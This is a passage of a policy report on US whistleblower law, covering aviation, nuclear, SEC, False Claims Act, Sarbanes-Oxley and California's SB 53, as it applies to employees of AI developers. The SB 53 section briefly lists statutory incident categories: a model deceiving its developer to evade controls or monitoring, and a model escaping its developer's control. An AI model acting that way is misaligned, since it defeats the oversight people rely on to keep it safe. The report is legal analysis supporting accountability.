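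The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The FAA pays for it but asked NASA to run it, since pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for instance, sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, and an analyst removes any other details that could identify her. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and in 2021 it said that NASA had never breached their confidentiality.

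The stamped strip is also worth something to her. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar records, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly
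- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it

Reports about crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so nobody can use the system to escape responsibility for a crash.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. It also contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often people make mistakes, because the waiver gives them a reason to report even trivial ones.

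Most reports come from people who operate aircraft. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 260. The waiver protects them from FAA penalties, but that is of little use to a factory inspector who thinks her manager is hiding defective parts. She mainly fears losing her job, and for protection against that she has to rely on AIR21.

### Boeing

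John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, the last seven as a quality manager at its 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. According to Fortune (2025), his lawyers filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017, shortly before he left with post-traumatic stress and panic attacks. He said that Boeing had subjected him to a hostile work environment for raising problems with the aircraft.

OSHA sided with Boeing in 2020. Boeing cited that decision in a statement to Fortune (2024), and said that it had dealt with the problems Barnett raised and that its engineers had found they did not affect safety. OSHA's reason is less clear. A news report reposted on the forum SkyGoFly quotes an internal OSHA email saying there was no evidence of "a violation of the underlying laws". This account is second-hand and may be incomplete. If that was OSHA's only reason, the agency applied a stricter test than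 the statute, which protects reports of *alleged* violations.

Barnett took the case to a Labor Department judge. In March 2024, after two days of testimony at the offices of Boeing's lawyers in Charleston, he died by suicide. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, reported that he had waited seven years without a hearing. His family sued Boeing for wrongful death, alleging that its retaliation had caused his illness and death. Boeing denied the allegation and agreed to settle for at least $50,000, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, according to Ewing's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case*.

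After seven years under AIR21, Barnett still had no ruling on whether Boeing had retaliated against him, although Congress had allowed 60 days for the investigation. No judge ever decided the question, so his case does not establish that he was right. If Boeing was innocent, the delay also denied the company a ruling in its favor. A nuclear worker in Barnett's position could have gone to federal court after one year.

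Other evidence suggests that his distrust was not unusual. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress ordered a panel of outside experts to examine the company's safety culture. According to Koenig (2024), the panel reported in February 2024 that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* quotes the panel's finding of "hesitation in reporting safety concerns for fear of retaliation," which the panel traced to managers' conflicts of interest. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more to do.

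The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to the FAA alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). By then AIR21 was more than twenty years old and Boeing was among the most closely regulated manufacturers in the country, but the people best placed to notice a defect were still afraid to report one.

### How complaints end

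OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in fiscal year 2025 under all the statutes it enforces. It opened a case for roughly a quarter of them and completed 3,245 cases. OSHA's latest published full breakdown of outcomes is for 2023. The table gives that year's figures and six-year totals, because few nuclear and aviation workers complain in any one year.

| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | All statutes, 2018–2023 | Section 211, 2018–2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 |
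|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found to have merit | 23 (0.6%) | 203 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 4,570 (24%) | 43 (27%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 10,808 (57%) | 91 (57%) | 330 (68%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 3,097 (16%) | 17 (11%) | 60 (12%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 325 (2%) | 6 (4%) | 0 |
| Total | 3,649 | 19,003 | 159 | 484 |

The merit rate is a poor measure of how well the law works, though an employee who reads that OSHA upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints may well decide not to file one. An employer that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA publishes a finding against it, so many of the strongest cases appear in the table's second row, as settlements. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, which raises the success rate for 2023 to 24%. The table also leaves out people whose complaints OSHA dismissed but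 who later won before a judge.

Filing a complaint is also cheap, and OSHA investigates at no charge to the employee, so some people file with little evidence. In 2024, only 41% of the retaliation concerns that the NRC received about reactors met its minimum standard, which requires facts suggesting that a safety report contributed to the punishment. Complaint counts also leave out any retaliation that the law deterred.

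The merit rate reveals little about how many employees who suffered retaliation receive a remedy. Suppose that out of 100 complaints, OSHA upholds one and the parties settle 24, and all 25 of those employees did suffer retaliation. If only 30 of the 100 employees suffered retaliation, 25 of those 30 received something, which is a good record. If 70 did, 45 of them received nothing. The merit rate is 1% in both cases. Telling them apart would require reinvestigating a random sample of the dismissed complaints. It would also help to know how much the settlements paid, which OSHA's tables do not include.

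By April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the few that had met the minimum standard and were already closed, 83% had ended because the worker withdrew. These withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some workers may have found another job or reached a private agreement, while others may have given up.

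Delay is easier to judge because the statutes set deadlines. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA reported that its open investigations were on average 151 days old in 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. This average covers cases under all the statutes and does not measure how long OSHA takes to decide a case, but it is well over the 30 days allowed under section 211 and the 60 under AIR21. Hearings and appeals add more time. OSHA also warned that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards.

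The same request proposed moving every whistleblower statute except the general workplace safety act, and a third of OSHA's whistleblower staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Section 211 and AIR21 would both move. Conn Maciel Carey said the practical effect was impossible to predict. The change could also affect AI employees, because the pending federal AI bill would send their retaliation complaints to the Labor Department.

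### Whether protection brings more reports, and more false ones

Counting complaints cannot show whether protection makes people more willing to report. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies the question indirectly, using unemployment insurance. American states pay different unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. A higher benefit makes dismissal less costly for workers but has no obvious connection with how dangerous a workplace is. The paper finds that workers made more safety complaints to OSHA when benefits were more generous.

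This is good evidence that the fear of losing income keeps people quiet. It is weaker evidence for laws like AIR21, because unemployment insurance pays within weeks and does not require the worker to prove why her employer dismissed her. A retaliation claim may pay far more, but only years later and only if she wins. The finding therefore supports quick, dependable help more than a generous remedy at the end of a long case. The payments would also have to be much larger in AI, because a few hundred dollars a week could matter a great deal to a warehouse worker but would hardly affect the decision of an engineer who earns half a million dollars a year.

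Employers object that protection also attracts reports from people who have something to gain. An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first, so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. The contributing-factor standard makes this more likely to work because it puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer. A company that documented her poor work before the report should be able to meet that burden, but one with sloppy records may keep her on or pay her to leave, even though it did nothing wrong.

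*Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this objection in a laboratory experiment. Participants played employers who could break the law, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Some employees were unproductive, which gave them a reason to make a false report to avoid dismissal. The experiment compared a lenient rule, which protected employees based on what they believed, with a stricter one that required facts to support the report.

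The lenient rule produced more true reports but also more false ones. Because each report was less likely to be true, prosecutors had less reason to investigate, and employers were deterred less. The stricter rule reduced these problems. The experiment therefore supports the employers' objection and counts against reasonable belief, the test that most American whistleblower laws use.

The result does not carry over easily to nuclear plants and aircraft. A laboratory participant who lies risks a little money, whereas an engineer who lies to a regulator risks her reputation and possibly prosecution. Regulators can also check many safety reports against physical evidence, for example by inspecting a bolt. The NRC's failure to substantiate most reactor concerns does not mean that workers invented them, because an honest worker can misread what she sees or lack the documents to prove it.

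A strict rule would also silence people who have good reason to suspect a danger but cannot yet prove it. If it costs $100,000 to investigate a report and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion, investigating is worthwhile even if only one report in 10,000 prevents an accident. This calculation favours the lenient rule where the feared harm is a disaster, provided that the regulator has enough staff to investigate. Otherwise, false reports may crowd out true ones, much as they did in the experiment.

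Legislators can discourage dishonest complaints without giving up the reasonable-belief standard. AIR21 lets the Labor Department order anyone who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That is too little to deter honest employees, and it probably deters few dishonest ones. OSHA's initial screening of complaints, which both AIR21 and section 211 require, seems more useful.

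### What AI lacks

An AI employee in the United States who reports a dangerous model has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to turn to. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and none can send specialists to interview a developer's employees about whether they feel safe raising concerns. The Labor Department can determine whether a company fired someone for making a report, but it has no particular expertise in judging whether a model could help build a weapon. If Congress gave AI workers only a retaliation claim at the Labor Department, it would copy half of the nuclear system, and an employee might win compensation without anyone examining the danger she reported.

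AI also lacks settled safety rules. An aircraft mechanic can compare a part with its approved design, but AI researchers still disagree about which test results should stop a release, and a developer can usually rewrite its own safety policy. This makes it harder for an employee to show that her concern was reasonable, or for an honest employer to show that it was not. A law that copied AIR21's wording, which relies on the FAA's rules, would protect AI employees very little because their industry has few rules to violate.

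A system like NASA's for AI would need developers to promise not to punish staff for what they report, and some means of enforcing that promise. NASA's system may look easier to copy because it collects near misses without first deciding who broke which rule, but pilots use it partly because the FAA can suspend their licences and promises not to. AI engineers have no such licence, and the punishment they fear would come from their employers.

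AI testing teams are small, so anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of thousands each month. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most small users of radioactive material because the company might work out who had complained.

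## Finance and government contracts: paying for information

A nuclear or aviation worker who wins a retaliation case recovers roughly what she lost. In finance and government contracting, Congress also offers whistleblowers a share of the money their information brings in. The SEC pays for tips about violations of securities law, and the False Claims Act lets private people sue companies that cheat the government. Both schemes can apply to an AI developer that lies about safety, though Congress did not write them with AI in mind.

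### From a tip to an award

Lena, the hypothetical tester whose employer told investors that a model had passed all its security tests, could use the SEC programme. She would start by sending the SEC a written tip. Her information has to be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. She also has to volunteer it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject.

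A whistleblower can stay anonymous when reporting to the SEC if a lawyer files the tip for her. The SEC then deals with the lawyer and learns her name only when it is about to pay her. She can't file an OSHA complaint anonymously.

If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and Lena has 90 days to claim an award. The award must be 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

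If the SEC orders the company to pay $40 million and collects $30 million, Lena's award is between $3 million and $9 million. The SEC sets a higher percentage if her information was important or she helped the investigators, and a lower one if she waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. At 20%, she receives $6 million. If her lawyer takes a third of the award, she keeps $4 million before tax.

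The SEC is more generous in smaller cases. If the largest possible award is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes she should get the full 30%. Lena would receive $4.5 million if the SEC collected only $15 million. But she would get nothing if the sanctions were $900,000, or as small as Foot Locker's penalty. Her award also depends on the company's ability to pay. In 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had saved its staff significant time, but paid nothing because it had collected no money.

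Companies object that awards tempt employees to go straight to the government without giving managers a chance to fix the problem. The SEC's rules are meant to reduce this temptation. An employee does not have to report internally, but doing so can raise her award percentage. If she then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as though it had arrived on the day of her internal report, so a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime does not count as having reported first.

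### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when contractors were selling the Union Army defective supplies. Under the act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

A whistleblower can enforce the False Claims Act through a *qui tam* suit, which a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of the money recovered. She files her complaint under seal, so the company does not see it while the Justice Department investigates. The department has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, although courts often extend the deadline, sometimes for years. If the department declines, she can pursue the case alone. Her share is 15% to 25% if the government takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not, as National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to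 Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) explains.

For example, a developer might sell a federal agency a $20 million AI system after falsely certifying that it passed its security tests. If the system is worthless to the agency, the government has lost $20 million and the developer owes $60 million plus penalties. Excluding penalties, the whistleblower receives between $9 million and $15 million if the government takes over the case, or between $15 million and $18 million if she pursues it alone and wins. The larger share compensates her for doing most of the work and for the greater risk of losing.

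The act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents. A victim can sue in federal court without first going to OSHA, and can recover double back pay.

Qui tam is powerful because whistleblowers can pursue a case alone, so an indifferent agency cannot end it by ignoring it. Companies have attacked this right as unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers in 2019, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit, reasoning that Zafirov was exercising the powers of a federal officer although no president, department head or court had appointed her.

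The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court held that a qui tam whistleblower is not an officer because she does not hold a continuing position. Her role lasts for one case, nobody can inherit it, and she receives a single payment if she wins.

The Eleventh Circuit's decision may do little to stop new constitutional challenges to qui tam, as Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* predicts. The court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge, one based on the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president and the other on the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Appeals are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and the Third Circuit case involves a jury award of more than $1.6 billion. At least three Supreme Court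 justices have voiced concern about qui tam, and the Court needs four votes to hear a case.

If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still sue companies under the act. But a whistleblower could no longer proceed without the department, and Congress would have to find another way to pay her. The SEC programme should survive such a ruling because the SEC brings its own cases.

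### How much the government receives and pays

The SEC received many tips and made few awards, according to its latest figures, which National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* compares with earlier years. The third column excludes tips from two people who have submitted a very large number of them. Its figures come from the SEC's 2025 report and Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*.

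| Fiscal year | Tips received | Tips without the two heaviest users | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about 11,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | about 11,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about 15,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | not published | about $158 million | 348 |

Annual award totals vary widely because a few very large awards dominate them. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to one person whose tip had led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That was almost a third of the year's total. In the first quarter of the same fiscal year, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

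In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% of those who received a final decision won something. An employee cannot easily estimate her own chances from this rate. Many of the claimants had sent tips that the SEC never used, and many people with useful tips never reached the claims stage because the SEC did not bring a case. The awards also relate to tips from earlier years.

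The fall in enforcement is a bad sign for future awards. After adjustments, the SEC obtained orders for about $860 million in 2026, down from about $2.7 billion in 2025. Even if it collected all of the 2026 total and every case came from a whistleblower, it could pay at most $258 million in awards. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that less than 7% of that year's 235 stand-alone actions, or at most 16, were against public companies and their subsidiaries. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says that such totals are not the most telling measure of enforcement. A smaller number of serious cases may protect investors better, but a whistleblower is paid only if her case is one of those the SEC brings.

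Qui tam suits, by contrast, have increased. Whistleblowers filed a record 980 in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly 1,300 in 2025 and more than 780 by just past the middle of 2026. The Justice Department reported False Claims Act settlements and judgments of more than $2.9 billion in 2024 and a record of more than $6.8 billion in 2025. These totals include cases without a whistleblower and judgments that courts may overturn on appeal. Some of the new suits come from "data miners", outsiders who search public records for suspicious payments, so the increase in suits does not prove that more insiders are reporting fraud.

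### Do rewards bring out the truth?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

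Dyck and colleagues studied the effect of rewards by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available. The researchers found no sign that the prospect of money also led to more frivolous suits.

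The difference is large, but rewards may not explain all of it. Health care fraud often shows up in bills that an ordinary employee can read, while accounting fraud may be visible only to a few people in the finance department. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), compares False Claims Act suits using differences in how federal appeals courts interpret the act. Some interpretations make it easier for a whistleblower to collect. Where the financial incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits, the Justice Department investigated for longer and took over a larger percentage of the suits, and a larger percentage ended in settlements.

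This is evidence against the objection that rewards attract weak cases. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, the department would probably have joined a smaller percentage of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may settle a weak suit to avoid the cost of fighting it.

The finding also may not apply to tip lines. A qui tam whistleblower needs a lawyer, who usually gets paid only if the suit succeeds and so has a reason to turn weak cases away. Anyone can send the SEC a tip for free. In 2025, two senders accounted for about 12,000 tips, or 44% of the total. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five that year, but they can still send tips. Staff still have to find the useful ones, and whistleblower lawyers quoted in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) say that AI is causing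 a surge in tips.

A reward programme can also deter fraud if managers worry that an employee will report it. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) tests this for the SEC programme, which the Dodd–Frank Act created in 2010. Some companies already faced a similar risk before then, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. The programme should have changed less for these companies than for others. The paper finds that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to the risk, relative to companies that already faced it.

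If this estimate is right, counting tips and awards misses much of the programme's benefit. But the estimate relies on indirect signs of fraud, because researchers cannot observe fraud that nobody has detected. The 2010 act also introduced rewards and stronger protection together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Another objection is that money crowds out moral motives. An engineer who would have reported a danger out of conscience might hesitate if her colleagues could say she did it for the money. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Participants played members of a firm that benefited from breaking the law at the public's expense, and employees could report it. In some versions employees could earn a reward for reporting, and in some they expected other participants to judge their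 decision.

In the experiment, rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken the effect of wanting social approval. The prospect of public judgment encouraged people to report when the public understood the harm, but discouraged them when the public understood it poorly. This is a concern for AI, where outsiders may not understand why a failed test matters. However, the experiment involved small sums and strangers, so it cannot reproduce the experience of reporting a friend or losing a career.

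The best evidence on whistleblowers' experience comes from interviews. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2010) spoke to 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits against drug makers. All said the reward had not motivated the suit. They cited integrity, justice, public safety and self-preservation instead.

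People have reason to describe their own motives generously, and the interviews took place after the whistleblowers had been paid. But a different kind of evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) judged from interviews and press coverage that at least 87% of 30 well-known whistleblowers had some moral motive. Financial incentives played a part in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely available. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some whistleblowers had both kinds of motive.

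The drug company interviews also partly ease the worry that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels. Of the 22 whistleblowers who had worked for the companies they sued, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally, even though they could earn a large share of the recovery by going straight to court. Everyone in the sample had won a settlement, so the interviews don't cover whistleblowers who lost.

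Even among the whistleblowers who won, thirteen reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce or other serious family conflict. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, and most thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. For the median Anthropic engineer, $3 million is a little over five years' pay, so someone who expects never to work in AI again might reasonably want more.

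### A lie about safety and a danger honestly disclosed

All this evidence concerns fraud, in which someone has usually gained money that a court can recover. An employee of an AI developer can use the same laws to report a danger only if it involves a kind of lie that those laws cover.

Lying to investors in a private or listed company can be securities fraud if the lie is important enough to affect their decisions. Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If a developer hid a failed safety test from investors in such a round, and the failure threatened its main product, an employee could report it to the SEC and might receive an award. The SEC says that companies' disclosures about AI are one of its priorities, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*.

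Vague assurances are harder to use because courts usually treat a sentence such as "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead an investor. A claim such as "the model passed all its security tests" is specific enough to be false. Even when a specific claim is false, investors may not care about the danger. If a model could help a terrorist but the developer would never have to pay for the damage, the developer can argue that omitting the danger did not affect the value of its shares.

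The False Claims Act applies when the customer is the government. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can violate the act by requesting payment while concealing that it has not met an important requirement of the contract. The Court called the test for whether a requirement is important "demanding". If officials knew about the failure and paid anyway, their payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not important to them.

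A developer can therefore avoid both laws by disclosing its risks frankly. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that developing more advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Files S-1 For IPO Ahead of Proposed November Nasdaq Debut* (2026). It added that a model could breach other systems during long periods of independent work, with possibly irreversible consequences. An employee who reports only that Anthropic's models carry these risks has not exposed a fraud.

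| What the developer does | SEC award | False Claims Act share |
|---|---|---|
| Tells investors that a model passed tests it failed | Possible | Only if it also misled a federal customer |
| Tells a federal customer the same thing to win a contract | Possible if investors were misled too | Possible |
| Discloses that a model is dangerous and releases it | No | No |
| Says nothing about the danger | Only if the silence makes another statement misleading | Only if it conceals a breach of an important requirement |

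A warning can also be deceptive if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this basis. Alphabet had reported no significant change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' private data. If an AI developer warned that its models "could" break into other companies while hiding that one already had, an employee with access to the logs could expose the deception. She would have no such case if the developer had announced the break-in.

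These limits give developers a good reason to be honest, which helps the public. But they also make the reward depend on how misleading the company has been. The reward may be smallest when a company admits to a grave danger and carries on, so rewards designed for AI would need a different trigger.

### Digital Realty and the order of reporting

The SEC rewards employees for reporting internally first, but a Supreme Court ruling makes this risky. Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He had not contacted the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with OSHA. Instead he sued under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which has its own ban on retaliation.

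In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so its ban on retaliation does not protect an employee who has reported only to her managers. The Court found this consistent with Congress's aim of encouraging people to contact the SEC. Some companies that supported this reading had earlier argued for more internal reporting, but the ruling gives well-advised employees a strong reason to contact the SEC before telling their managers.

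Suppose Lena earns $500,000 a year and spends two years out of work before winning her case. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she recovers $1 million in back pay. The Dodd-Frank Act would double this to $2 million, let her go directly to federal court and generally give her six years to sue. But Lena does not qualify, because she wrote only to her supervisor and the act requires a written report to the SEC before the company retaliates. The company does not have to know about that report. According to the Court, the act also protects someone who reports both to the SEC and internally and is fired for the internal report.

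### What a stock market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection covers companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and many of their subsidiaries. Anthropic met neither condition until November 2026. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its employees can now bring a retaliation claim if the company punishes them for telling a supervisor about suspected securities fraud, whether or not they have contacted the SEC.

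OpenAI's employees cannot yet do this on the same basis. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but a confidential filing does not by itself bring it under the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley. Sam Altman called that autumn an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the listing until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The listing still had no date on 5 December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

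A lawyer for an OpenAI employee might also cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of private firms that work as contractors for listed companies. OpenAI supplies many listed companies. But *Lawson* concerned employees of firms that advised investment funds, where the funds themselves had no employees, and lower courts have been reluctant to extend it to everyone whose employer has a listed customer. Relying on that argument when reporting a concern internally would be risky.

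The listing gives Anthropic's employees three further advantages. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of mail and wire fraud as well as securities fraud, so an employee who believes the company is lying to customers online to get their money may also have a claim. The company cannot use an employment contract to force such a claim into private arbitration, where the public would probably never hear of it. It must also have a way for employees to send anonymous concerns about accounting to the board's audit committee, although the law does not require the committee to hear concerns about dangerous models.

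A listed company also has to make many more statements to investors, including quarterly and annual reports that its chief executive and finance chief must certify. Employees can compare the specific claims in these reports with what they know. If the annual report describes a safety process that the company has abandoned, an engineer can point to the sentence. A private company may have said the same thing only in a confidential presentation that she never saw.

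Some AI staff already worked for listed companies, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. US courts have generally refused to apply the Sarbanes-Oxley protection to people who work abroad, so a DeepMind researcher in London may have no American retaliation claim. The SEC does, however, accept tips from other countries and can pay for them.

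The listing does not help an Anthropic employee whose only complaint is that a risk the company has described to investors is too great to take. The Irish Times reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. An employee who told her manager the same thing, without alleging that anyone had lied, would not be reporting fraud, so Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her from being fired for it.

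## California's frontier AI law and other state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, protects some AI employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. An employee who thinks her company is taking too great a risk, but who can't accuse it of lying, may have a claim under SB 53 even though she has none under Sarbanes-Oxley.

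SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also adds a short chapter of whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

### Who counts as a covered employee

The rules apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to perform that many. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

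Only a "covered employee" can use the new protections. She must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
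- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

People who test models for dangerous abilities clearly qualify, and security engineers who protect the weights probably do too. It is less clear whether a company lawyer qualifies, or a researcher who studies deception in models but has no formal responsibility for preventing it. The developer has some influence over who qualifies because it writes the job descriptions.

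The law also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting notices in the workplace or by giving each of them a written notice to acknowledge every year. A signed acknowledgement is useful evidence that the company considered the employee covered.

### Reporting a danger or a violation

A covered employee may report a danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident, with a model playing a material part in it, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

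- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information already public in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

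This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If a model can coach a criminal gang through a $2 billion attack on a hospital network, the risk probably does not qualify, because humans would be directing the attack and a computer virus is not one of the listed weapons. Harm spread over many incidents does not qualify either, even if a chatbot contributes to 60 separate suicides.

The law also gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk must be. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, but a developer could argue that 1% is too low to be material. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, but the company's lawyers can still dispute each part of the definition.

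She may also report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, and this may be the more useful protection. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

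Before 2026, an employee whose company broke its own safety policy might have had nothing illegal to report. Now a large developer that breaks its published framework breaks California law, and an employee can show this by comparing the document with what happened. But because the developer writes the framework, it can make vague promises that are hard to break, or weaken a promise and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days.

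### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to any of these recipients:

- the California attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

California's frontier AI law does not list journalists or third-party evaluators such as METR, which examines developers' models, among the recipients of protected disclosures. The omission of evaluators may matter to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. More strangely, the list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers and the public. An evaluator who reports there has to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

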